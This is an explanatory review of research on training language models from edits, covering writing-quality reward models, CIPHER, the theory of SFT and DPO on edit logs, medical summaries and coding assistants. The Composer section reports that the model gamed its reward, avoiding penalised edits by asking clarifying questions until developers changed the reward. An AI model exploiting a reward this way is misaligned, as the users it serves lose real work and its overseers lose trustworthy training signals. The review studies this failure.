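WQRM's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from Synthetic Mirror and the LAMP test set, since o3 did as well or better on the other three sets. Synthetic Mirror is weak evidence of literary judgement, because a program that only detects AI text gets a perfect score on it. WQRM may have largely learned to detect AI text too. In every LAMP pair, only the better paragraph contains words written by a person, so preferring human-sounding text would nearly always give the right answer.

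But WQRM must do more than detect AI text, since it beat Pangram by 16 points on the LAMP test set and by 20 on Style Mimic, where people wrote both texts. When the researchers applied a writer's edits one at a time, the median score also rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model had trained only on paragraphs with no edits or all of them. WQRM scored barely above chance on LM Arena, which is consistent with the gap between professional and public taste.

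### Choosing among twenty revisions

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the full record of each edit. The models learned to revise a draft in three steps:

1. List the faulty phrases and their categories.
2. Write a replacement for each phrase.
3. Output the paragraph with all the replacements made.

The fine-tuned model wrote 20 revisions of each of 100 new drafts, which covered fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. WQRM scored the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a revision chosen at random from those left, and the revision with the highest score. Three of the writers judged each set.

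The top-scoring revisions had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for random revisions and 2.26 for drafts. Fine-tuning on the edits seems to have helped only a little by itself, even after WQRM had removed the revisions it scored lowest. Selecting the best of many revisions produced most of the improvement, as it did in NVIDIA's system. The study included no paragraphs edited by writers, so it doesn't show how close the selected revisions came to professional work. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the results as nowhere near expert quality.

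The writers agreed with WQRM about which of two texts was better in 66% of all pairs, and in 72.2% of pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. The abstract reports both figures, which are easy to misread as win rates for the selected revisions. A single writer agreed with WQRM only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and agreement reached 80% when they differed by more than three points.

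A high score does not guarantee a faithful revision. In one example, a narrator recalls showing their father a first novel. WQRM gave the draft 3.30 and the selected revision 6.84. The revision is shorter and plainer, but it adds that death "loomed over" the narrator. The addition is harmless in fiction, but in a personal essay it would be an invented fact.

Other researchers have since used WQRM to measure writing quality. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), it gave slightly higher scores to less predictable passages. *POLARIS* (2026) objects in general to using trained reward models for writing, because they reduce quality to one number and can become outdated as the model being trained changes how it writes. The second objection also applies to using WQRM on newer models, because it learned from drafts by models from 2024.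 Language models without special training are not an obvious replacement, since in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) they matched people's writing preferences only 53.9% of the time, barely above chance.

### Faults that editing leaves in place

LAMP's drafts are single paragraphs, so its writers could not fix a predictable plot or a badly paced ending. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing LAMP's method on recent models. They had Gemini rewrite the seven kinds of fault in 278 Gemini stories, using examples from professional writers. The stories most likely came from Gemini 3 Flash, the model used for the rest of their Gemini stories. They then applied a classifier that distinguishes human from AI stories by narrative choices such as flashbacks and subplots, ignoring style.

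The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Rewriting phrases had barely changed the stories' structure. This suggests that LAMP's taxonomy omits some of the most persistent differences between AI and human stories. For example, across five models from late 2025 and 2026, 79% of AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of human ones. The classifier ignores style by design, so readers may still have found the edited stories better.

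*CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct a story's larger structure. It estimates which narrative features make the story resemble AI writing, then prompts a language model to rewrite the whole story with up to five changes, such as delaying a revelation. This worked better than a general request to rewrite or the same number of randomly chosen instructions, including in a study with human judges. The system is designed to make stories more like human writing rather than to improve their quality directly.

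The follow-up to LAMP contains some evidence that content matters as much as wording. With prompts of about 30 words, the median WQRM scores for all the models ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. When the prompts were about 180 words long and supplied the events and feelings to include, the strongest models' medians rose to around 7.0. MFA students working from the same detailed prompts had a median of 8.6. The comparison with people is partly circular, because the researchers had retrained WQRM on published human paragraphs that they scored 7.5 or 10. The models' improvement with detailed prompts does not depend on those scores in the same way.

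Nobody appears to have repeated LAMP's ranking study with 2026 models. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim et al., 2025) is the nearest check on later models, a small study in which professional writers read passages closely and judged individual expressions. For GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that an expression counted as creative were about half those for human text. With only five passages per model, the 95% intervals for these odds ratios run from about 0.3 to 0.9.

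Another approach trains on finished human writing and needs no editor. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only prompts and examples, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. LAMP's methods have not come close to that result, but nobody has compared the two kinds of training on the same task. Imitating a known author also gives the model a clearer target than LAMP's writers had, because they were trying to improve prose that had no particular author's voice.

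*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) takes its examples of good fiction from public-domain books and uses the original author's continuation of a story as the reference. These books give a model examples of good prose, but they don't identify which of its own writing habits it should drop.

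## Edits that users make in their own work

People also edit a model's drafts because they need the result, unlike LAMP's writers and NVIDIA's editors, who were paid to improve texts they had no use for. An office worker fixes an email before sending it, a programmer changes a suggested function, and a doctor corrects a note before signing it. Software that saves both versions collects training data without requiring extra work from users.

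In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) describe learning from such edits as a series of rounds. Round $t$ has four steps:

1. The user provides a context $x_t$, which contains the request and anything else the software can see, such as an open document or a calendar.
2. The model writes a draft $y_t$.
3. The user edits the draft into $y'_t$, or leaves it alone, in which case $y'_t = y_t$.
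4. The software records the cost $c_t = \Delta(y_t, y'_t)$, where $\Delta$ is the edit distance.

The aim is to keep the total amount of editing low over all rounds. There is no separate test, because every use of the model adds to that total and provides a new edit to learn from.

These edits cost nothing to collect, and the users who make them have a stake in the text. Misra and colleagues argue that this stake makes it reasonable to expect edits of decent quality. That is plausible for faults that would embarrass or harm the user, but less convincing for other faults, because a busy person stops editing once the text is good enough to send.

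### What an edit can mean

If the user leaves the draft of the notice about Friday's meeting unchanged, the draft may have been right. The user may also have sent it without reading it, or given up on it and phoned everyone instead. The edit distance is zero in all three cases, so a log that holds only the two texts isn't enough to distinguish them.

Changed drafts are ambiguous too. Suppose the model correctly writes "3 pm" and the user changes it to "4 pm" because the manager has just moved the meeting again. The edit looks exactly like the correction of an error, but no model could have produced "4 pm" from the request. A change from "moved" to "shifted" is probably just a matter of taste.

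Doctors often add new information when they edit notes drafted by a model. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,000 medical notes that a commercial system had drafted from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. The doctors came from more than 50 specialties across the United States. The paper estimated that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. A doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit, or something a colleague had told them.

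Some systems therefore learn from only part of what users change. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a tool that logs how support staff edit machine-written notes. A language model and human reviewers compare the original and edited notes, and only pairs in which the edit is a clear improvement go into the training data, because other edits may reflect one person's habits or one customer's case. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps people coordinate with others by email, learns from changes to an email's format and style and ignores changes to its content.

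### CIPHER: preferences stored as words

Gao and colleagues decided not to change the model's weights at all. Fine-tuning a model for each of millions of users would be expensive, and it could undo behaviour that the developer had checked in safety tests before release. Their algorithm, CIPHER, writes short descriptions of what the user seems to like and puts the relevant ones in later prompts. In each round it does the following:

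1. It converts the new context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar past contexts (one or five, depending on the version).
2. It retrieves the descriptions stored with those contexts. If there are several, a language model merges them into one.
3. The model writes a draft with this description in its prompt.
4. If the user makes substantial edits, a language model compares the two texts and writes a new description of the preference that best explains the changes.
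5. CIPHER stores the description with the context.

After a user repeatedly turned summaries of Wikipedia pages into lists, one stored description read "Concise and factual writing style, bullet-point formatting". The user can read and correct a description like this, unlike a change in the weights.

If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER skips step 4 and stores the description it just used. Gao and colleagues added this rule because a language model given two identical texts tends to describe the user as having no preferences. The rule counts a draft with little or no editing as approved, so a draft that the user never read would strengthen the description that produced it.

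The researchers tested CIPHER on summarising documents and writing emails from notes, in an environment called PRELUDE. The documents came from five sources and the notes from four, and each source had its own hidden preferences. News articles, for instance, had to be summarised as playful stories for young children, and film reviews as questions and answers. The model was not told which source a document came from.

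GPT-4 simulated the user. It first judged whether the draft satisfied the hidden preferences, and rewrote the draft only if it didn't. Without the first step, GPT-4 edited every draft, including good ones. Each experiment ran for 200 rounds, so dividing the total amount of editing by 200 gives the average per draft.

| Method (best version for each task) | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 tokens | 156 tokens |
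| Past edits shown to the model as examples | 193 | 155 |
| CIPHER | 165 | 42 |
| True preferences given to the model | 33 | 9 |

The version of CIPHER that did best on summaries reduced the edit cost by 31% for summaries and 68% for emails. The version that did best on emails reduced it by 26% for summaries and 73% for emails. The two versions used different methods of finding similar contexts.

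Remembering which preference belongs to which context mattered a great deal. An alternative that inferred one description of the user's preferences from all past edits did worse on summaries than no learning, presumably because it applied the style of children's stories or tweets to everything. On summaries, CIPHER closed only about 37% of the gap between no learning and using the true preferences, even with retrieval. Gao and colleagues found that failures most often occurred because the language model misread the edit. For example, it often overlooked that the user wanted a brief text.

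The email results are harder to interpret. In the version that needed the least editing, the inferred description was closest to the correct set of preferences only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several of the email preferences overlap ("casual tone" in one set, "informal, conversational" in another), so a description of the wrong set may still have helped. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) rebuilt the environment with preferences that overlap as little as possible and differ from how the model writes by default.

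Gao and colleagues also ran two small tests with people they knew. In the first, seven judges compared 15 pairs of summaries, and in 11 pairs the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the one from the method that shows past edits. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to CIPHER would occur about 6% of the time. In the second test, three people edited 20 summaries, some by CIPHER and others by the model that had the true preferences. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged and 77% of the others.

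In both tests the researchers told people which preferences to apply, so the results show that people and GPT-4 roughly agree on whether a text is, say, brief and full of emojis, but not that CIPHER can work out a real person's preferences from their edits.

### Three ways to train on a log of edits

Misra and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CIPHER, fine-tune the model instead. They start from a log of $n$ past interactions, each with a context $x_i$, a draft $y_i$ and an edited answer $y'_i$. The log can come from one person or from many people who share some preferences, such as the staff of a company. It supports three kinds of training.

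SFT maximises the average log-probability of the edited answers:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i)$$

DPO treats each edited answer as preferred to its draft. With $g(y)$ again the log-probability an answer has gained in training, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\beta g(y'_i) - \beta g(y_i)\big)$$

The remaining method learns to predict the edit distance. It looks for a function $f$ that minimises

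$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f(x_i, y_i) - c_i\big)^2$$

and then uses reinforcement learning to find a model whose drafts have a low predicted cost, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. A predictor can be badly wrong about drafts unlike any in the log, and reinforcement learning would seek out the ones it wrongly considers cheap. Misra and colleagues guard against this by considering every cost function that fits the log well and using the highest cost that any of them predicts. Computing that maximum is impractical for language models, so they analysed this method mathematically but did not run it.

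### Why partial edits limit supervised fine-tuning

The analysis begins with a definition of the best possible model. Let $c(x, y)$ be the average edit distance when users receive draft $y$ in context $x$. The ideal model takes the original model's probabilities and shifts them towards drafts that need little editing:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{c(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

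Under this definition, a draft is good if people leave it alone, whatever their reason for doing so.

Misra and colleagues then make two assumptions about users. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$. The balance assumption is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

In words, if the ideal model is three times as likely to write $y'$ as $y$, users are three times as likely to change $y$ into $y'$ as to make the opposite change. The other assumption is that the user has a probability of at least $\gamma$ of producing the single best answer, whatever the draft.

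Together these imply that editing brings the text closer to the ideal. The measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If $q \circ \pi$ denotes the distribution of answers after users have edited the drafts of model $\pi$, then

$$\| q \circ \pi - \pi^* \|_{TV} \le (1 - \gamma)\, \| \pi - \pi^* \|_{TV}$$

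Mathematicians call this a contraction. It holds because at least a share $\gamma$ of the edits ends at the same best answer whatever the starting draft, so only the remaining $1 - \gamma$ can depend on the draft. If $\gamma = 0.3$, a distance of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.35 after one round of editing. After three rounds it is at most $0.5 \times 0.7^3$, or about 0.17.

A toy case with two possible answers makes this concrete. Suppose the ideal model would write answer A 75% of the time and answer B 25% of the time, while the current model does the reverse, so that the distance is 0.5. Users change B into A with probability 0.3 and A into B with probability 0.1, which satisfies the balance assumption because both ratios are three to one. After one round of editing, the share of A is

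$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.45$$

The distance has fallen to 0.30, within the limit of 0.35.

SFT on this log teaches the model to write A 45% of the time. A million more edits would make the 45% more precise but would not move it to 75%, because SFT imitates the edited answers and many are still B. This is the error floor in Misra and colleagues' theorem on SFT. Their bound has one part that shrinks as the log grows and another, proportional to $1 - \gamma$ times the original distance, that does not. The floor is lower for thorough editors, who have a high $\gamma$, than for hurried ones.

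DPO avoids the floor by using the direction of the edits. In the toy case, 22.5% of all drafts are Bs that users change into A, and 2.5% are As that users change into B, so the odds that an edit favours A are 9:1. With $\beta$ set to 1, DPO fits these odds by multiplying the ratio of A to B by nine. This raises the ratio from 1:3 to 3:1, which gives A the ideal share of 75%.

The same calculation works for any pair of answers that satisfies the balance assumption:

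$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\, q(y \mid y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')} \cdot \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi^*(y)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The left side is the odds that a logged pair began as $y$ and ended as $y'$, with the context omitted. The right side depends only on how much editing each answer needs. This is the standard preference model behind reward models and DPO, with the amount of editing in place of a score. A small improvement is therefore as valid a training example as a complete rewrite, and $\gamma$ does not appear in the theorem on DPO.

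DPO also needs coverage, which means that the logged pairs must resemble the texts the trained model will write. Otherwise, the model may fit the log well and still be wrong about everything outside it. The log in the toy case contains both possible answers, but a log of emails contains almost none of the enormous number of ways an email could be worded.

Learning the edit cost requires that the original model already writes near-ideal answers reasonably often, and that the edit cost follows a pattern simple enough to learn from the log.

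SFT can also get past its floor if the developer repeats it in rounds. In each round, users edit the latest model's drafts, and the developer trains the next model on those edits. Misra and colleagues prove that the average shortfall then approaches zero, but their schedule requires more edits in each round, about twice as many as in the previous one when $\gamma = 0.3$.

These theorems are more useful for identifying what matters than for producing numbers. The balance assumption requires every edit to have some chance of happening in reverse, so people who correct "2 pm" to "3 pm" would occasionally have to make the opposite change, which careful users almost never do. The assumption about $\gamma$ is even less realistic for long texts, because the chance that someone turns an arbitrary draft into one particular 200-word email is close to zero. With $\gamma$ that small, the guarantee for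 SFT is almost meaningless.

### Strong and weak simulated users

To test the theory, Misra and colleagues adapted the PRELUDE tasks. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B, another open model, played the user. A strong user edits a draft to satisfy every hidden preference for that kind of document. A weak user picks a few of those preferences at random, so one edit might shorten a summary without adding the emojis it should also have. The same finished text would satisfy both users, but the weak user moves towards it more slowly.

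The researchers collected 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails from each kind of user and trained a model on each log. They then measured how much a strong user edited 200 new drafts. The table gives the edit distance divided by the length of the draft, averaged over three runs. This ratio can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Method | Summaries, strong-user log | Summaries, weak-user log | Emails, strong-user log | Emails, weak-user log |
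|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT performed as the theory predicts. On summaries, it cut editing by over 40% when trained on logs from strong users, but hardly at all with logs from weak users. DPO did better than SFT on both sets of weak-user logs, but its lead on summaries was smaller than the variation between SFT runs.

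The theory does not explain DPO's worst result. After training on strong users' summaries, the model needed more editing (1.08) than it had with no training (0.95) or after training on weak users' edits. Misra and colleagues found that DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the repetitions had to be cut off before measuring. The DPO loss allows this because it can fall even when both texts in a pair become less likely. A strong user's edited answer differs from the draft in many more places than a weak user's, which may have made DPO more likely to fail, but nobody tested this.

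Adding the SFT loss to the DPO loss, as Meta did for Llama 3, brought the figure down from 1.08 to 0.21, the best result in the table. On emails from weak users, however, the combination scored 0.49, no better than the model without this training. Misra and colleagues suspect that they weighted the two losses poorly. They chose the weight by checking how well each model predicted 200 held-out edits, and when the edits come from weak users, this check favours models that predict incomplete edits well.

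Their other way of combining methods postpones the choice until the model is in use. The developer trains one model with SFT, one with DPO and one with the combined loss. For each new request, an algorithm picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

Here $C$ is the total edit cost of that model's drafts so far, $N$ is the number of times the algorithm has picked it, and $t$ is the number of requests. The first term favours the model whose drafts have needed the least editing. The second favours rarely used models, so that the algorithm does not abandon one after a few drafts that happen to need heavy editing.

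Misra and colleagues present this approach as more robust because it has the smallest worst-case shortfall, though by their measure the difference is tiny (0.159 against 0.161 for the combined loss). By the averages in the table, it never trails the best method by more than 0.09, while the combined loss trails by 0.15 on one log. But users edit less on average over the four logs with the combined loss (0.35 against 0.38), and this was also true when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the test user. A developer who can try the combined loss on real users first may not need the more elaborate scheme.

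### Do simulated users edit like people?

In all these results, a language model simulates the user. The simulated user applies a written list of preferences to every draft without fatigue, has no facts that the drafting model lacks, and never discards a draft to write its own text. The tests therefore mostly lack the ambiguities that make real logs difficult.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with human and LLM-simulated users. A model summarised Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One method showed the model up to five previous edits, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a model that learned nothing, and they hardly improved over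 the remaining rounds.

The benefit largely disappeared when people did the editing. Participants whose model was given past edits edited no less by their tenth summary than at the start. Those whose model kept a list edited less, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because the method made participants wait longer for each summary, and those who stayed mostly just deleted sentences. The researchers concluded that neither method had helped.

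GPT-4o and the human participants also wrote differently. GPT-4o's edited summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o's style was easier to infer because it was more extreme and more consistent. The small human test of CIPHER may show a similar difference. People changed about 21 tokens in each of CIPHER's summaries, assuming those made up half of the 20 tested, while the GPT-4 user changed an average of 165 per round over 200 rounds.

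The study had only 30 usable participants, split among three methods, which is too few to support firm conclusions. Its algorithms left out CIPHER's search for similar contexts, so it is not a fair test of CIPHER. The participants also received money or course credit for working on texts they would never use, and people writing their own emails might take more care.

The researchers kept 30 of the 64 people who finished. They excluded 18 for working implausibly fast and 16 more for leaving the first summary unchanged, which they took as a sign of low effort. They acknowledge that people could equally have left it unchanged because it was good. A company with a log of edits has to choose between the same two explanations for every unchanged draft, usually without knowing how carefully the user read it.

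Even among the 30, how much participants edited a summary was only weakly related to the rating they had given it beforehand. The correlation between rating and edit distance was −0.32, about as weak as among LAMP's professional writers.

*PREDICT* (2024) raises a different objection to PRELUDE, that the draft influences what the user writes. In its replacement environment, the user and the model write separate answers to the same task. This shows the user's preferences more clearly, but it removes the main attraction of edits because the user has to write a full answer.

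Simulated users are good enough for rejecting weak algorithms with little effort. If a method can't learn from a tireless user with consistent tastes, it is unlikely to learn from a distracted one. Experiments with simulated users also show that how complete the edits are affects which training method works. But they give little reason to expect a 73% reduction in real users' editing, and they cannot show what happens when users have information the model lacks.

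### Training on facts the model could not have known

Jeong and colleagues examined that last problem. They could not publish real doctors' edits, so they built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital stays in a public collection of medical records. Three small open models drafted a summary of each stay from the notes written before discharge. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written. A clinician had therefore recorded every added fact, but some of those facts appeared nowhere in the notes the drafting model had seen.

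SFT on the edited summaries made the models cover more of what clinicians consider important, but it also made them less accurate. On a five-point scale of accuracy relative to the notes, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2.92 to 1.95. The models had learned to include certain kinds of details, and they made up those details when the notes did not contain them.

To remedy this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 split each revision into small, single-purpose changes and check whether the notes supported each one. They reversed only the unsupported changes before training. Models trained on these filtered summaries kept much of the improvement in coverage, with little or no loss of accuracy.

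Nurse practitioners compared the models' summaries of ten hospital stays. In eight cases, they found the untrained model's summary better supported by the notes than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits matched or beat the untrained model in nine cases.

A filter for edits that reflected personal taste worked less well. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts in only 13 of 25 cases on whether an edit reflected general practice or one clinician's habits, and the experts were unanimous on just 16. Removing the supposedly personal edits also reduced the gain in coverage.

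The share of unsupported facts in this dataset may be higher than in real use, because the drafts were much shorter than the clinicians' summaries and GPT-5.5 had to add a lot. Some notes may also be missing from the public records. But the problem doesn't depend on the exact share, and it affects any training that rewards the edited answer for containing what the user added. CIPHER is less at risk because it stores a description of the user's style, not the added facts, although a badly worded description such as "include recent test results" could cause the same problem.

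### Coding assistants that learn from their users

The best-documented commercial uses are in programming, where software can record what happens to a suggestion after it appears. In November 2025, GitHub described how it trained a Copilot model to predict a programmer's next change. Its first attempt used pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than a model without this training. Pull requests leave out the intermediate steps, the abandoned attempts and the moments when it is best to change nothing.

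GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and fine-tuned on those, which produced the first version that beat general-purpose models. A small, carefully selected set of sessions worked better than a larger one. The sessions mostly showed people editing code rather than correcting a model's drafts. SFT could show the model good suggestions but not what makes a suggestion bad, so GitHub added reinforcement learning, with another language model as the judge.

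Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains on users' reactions directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that proposes changes as people type and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

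$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so users gained mainly from fewer interruptions.

For Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, the signal is closer to edit cost. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) that they turn users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours. In a test with real users, the share of the model's edits that remained in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they were measured with people doing their own work, and neither CIPHER nor Misra and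 colleagues' methods have yet shown gains in that setting.

The model also learned to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions when a change was risky, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. A penalty based on edit distance has a similar flaw. A blank draft receives a large penalty because the user must write everything, but a question may lead to a reply instead of an edit and so receive no penalty.

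### Who agreed to the training?

Users make these edits for their own purposes, so they may not know that a company is learning from the edits. Gao and colleagues call for developers to ask users for permission before releasing a model that learns from their edits, and to let users withdraw that permission at any time.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), published on 25 March, announced that from 24 April the company would train on data from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The data include code that users type, the surrounding files and, in GitHub's words, "Outputs accepted or modified by you". Users who had already refused an earlier form of data collection stayed opted out.

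Customers on the Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, as is code in repositories that a company owns. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft and other companies in its group, but not with outside model providers. It does not train on private repositories stored "at rest", but it can use the private code that Copilot processes while someone is working on it.

GitHub justifies the change by saying that training on data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gives no figures and does not say whether it trains on modified outputs with SFT, preference pairs or something else. Because of the exemptions, many of the edits will come from students, hobbyists and independent programmers, while most large companies' code stays out.

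Withdrawal is simple with CIPHER, because a user's stored descriptions can be deleted. Withdrawal is much harder after fine-tuning, because the influence of one user's edits is spread through the model's weights along with the influence of other users' edits. In its announcement, GitHub promises not to train on the data of people who opt out, but does not describe removing anything from a model already trained on their data. Cursor's two posts do not discuss consent.

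## Training on the corrected words, or on the model's own revised answers

Editors usually leave most of a draft unchanged. When an editor changes 20 of a draft's 400 tokens, 95% of the targets in SFT on the edited answer are tokens the editor didn't touch. The same imbalance led NVIDIA's edit model to copy its drafts.

Several methods from 2026 try to focus training on what the correction changed. Edit-based training computes the loss only on the words that the correction changed. Self-distillation needs no replacement text because the model, given a critique in its prompt, indicates which words of the draft should have been different. In nearly all of these experiments, the corrections came from programs or other models, so the results apply to human corrections only under conditions that few people have tested.

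### Replacing the first fault

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, teach a model to obey instructions about how it reasons, such as working in Chinese or without commas. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and they often ignore such instructions there. Each training example takes shape in five steps:

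1. The model answers a prompt that contains the instruction.
2. An editor finds the first place where the answer breaks the instruction.
3. The editor replaces as little text as possible at that place.
4. The model continues from the corrected text, and its old continuation is discarded.
5. The editor checks the new continuation, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the answer complies. An example that still fails after ten edits is thrown away.

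In one example, the model has to reason in Chinese and answer in English. It starts reasoning in English, so the editor inserts a little Chinese, repeating this until the model continues in Chinese on its own. The model then also starts its final answer in Chinese, and a last edit switches it to English. Replacements average less than two tokens.

Simple scripts and GPT-5 make all the edits here, with no human editors. The scripts handle capital letters, commas and word limits, and GPT-5 handles languages, required disclaimers and faulty JSON (a format for structured data).

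Let $s_k$ be the prompt and all the text before fault $k$, and let $y_k^\star$ be the editor's replacement. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{edit}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim D^{\pi}_{\text{fail}}}\big[-\log \pi(y_k^\star \mid s_k)\big]$$

where $D^{\pi}_{\text{fail}}$ is the distribution of places at which the model $\pi$ goes wrong. This is the SFT loss with everything except the replacements left out. Applied to the notice about Friday's meeting, it would have two main targets: "Friday's" at the point where the draft began with "Please", and "3" where the draft had "2". The words "meeting has moved to" would not count.

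A second, equally weighted term keeps the model's probabilities close to the original model's on the text it wrote after each correction. Each term is an average over its own tokens, so a handful of replaced tokens counts as much as the hundreds or thousands around them.

The method resembles a form of imitation learning called DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. When a learner only copies an expert's complete demonstrations, one mistake can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, and it never sees how to recover. DAgger lets the learner act, then asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached. In edit-based training, those situations are the texts $s_k$. The offline version collects them once, from the untrained model, while the online version keeps collecting new ones as the model improves.

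### Same texts, different targets

Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on six kinds of instruction. They then tested it on those six, on three new kinds (such as comparing two approaches before choosing one), and on 400 olympiad mathematics problems with no reasoning instruction.

| Training | Trained instructions followed | New instructions followed | Olympiad problems solved |
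|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| SFT on the whole edited answers | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| SFT on GPT-5's whole answers | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Reinforcement learning | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Offline edits | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Online edits | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The most informative comparison is between 40% and 87%, because both methods used the same edited answers and differed mainly in which tokens counted toward the loss. The extra term that keeps the model close to its starting point does not explain the gap, since offline training without it still reached 85%.

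The untouched text probably does little harm in SFT, but it does hold the model in place. For text that a model samples from itself, the average push on its parameters is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Training on a fixed set of such samples therefore mostly reinforces the way the model already writes, which is consistent with the SFT model's unchanged mathematics score and poor compliance.

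Training on whole answers from GPT-5 taught Qwen the instructions well but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points. Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between GPT-5's reasoning and Qwen's own. This is the familiarity hypothesis from the experiments on programs, though the effect here is much larger. With 400 problems, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the online model's two-point drop could be due to chance, while the offline model's four-point drop is less likely to be.

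Reinforcement learning received only a score for whether the reasoning complied. The untrained model never followed the JSON instruction, so there was no success to reinforce, and compliance stayed at 0% in all three runs. An editor can still correct those failed outputs. The difference was larger with Nemotron, an NVIDIA model, where reinforcement learning raised compliance from 8% to 13% and online edits raised it to 96%.

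Offline training scored 68% on new instructions, and online training scored 34%. The proposed explanation is that online edits come to concentrate on the faults that persist longest on the six trained instructions, while the offline data keep the full range of early faults. This is plausible, but the offline result also depends on the term that holds the model near its starting point. Without that term, the offline score fell to 30%. The online model was trained with the term too, so the term can't fully explain the difference.

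These results measure how well the model obeys, not whether its answers are better. In a further experiment, the model learned to draft a response, review it against the user's requirements and revise it if needed, with GPT-5.4 correcting the reviews and revisions. On the kinds of requirement used in training, compliance rose from 85% to 96% for prompts with one requirement. On other kinds, it fell from 93% to 91%. The model's main weakness was noticing faults. Of 631 faulty first drafts, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about one in nine.

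### Would it work with a person's edits?

A person could take the editor's place in this loop, but would have to wait for a new continuation after every small correction, up to ten times per answer. Edits to finished drafts are much easier to get, and a developer could compute the loss on only the words that changed. But the later changes then apply to text the model might never have written once the first fault was fixed. This hardly matters in a one-sentence notice but is a serious problem in a long argument, where everything after a wrong step may depend on that step.

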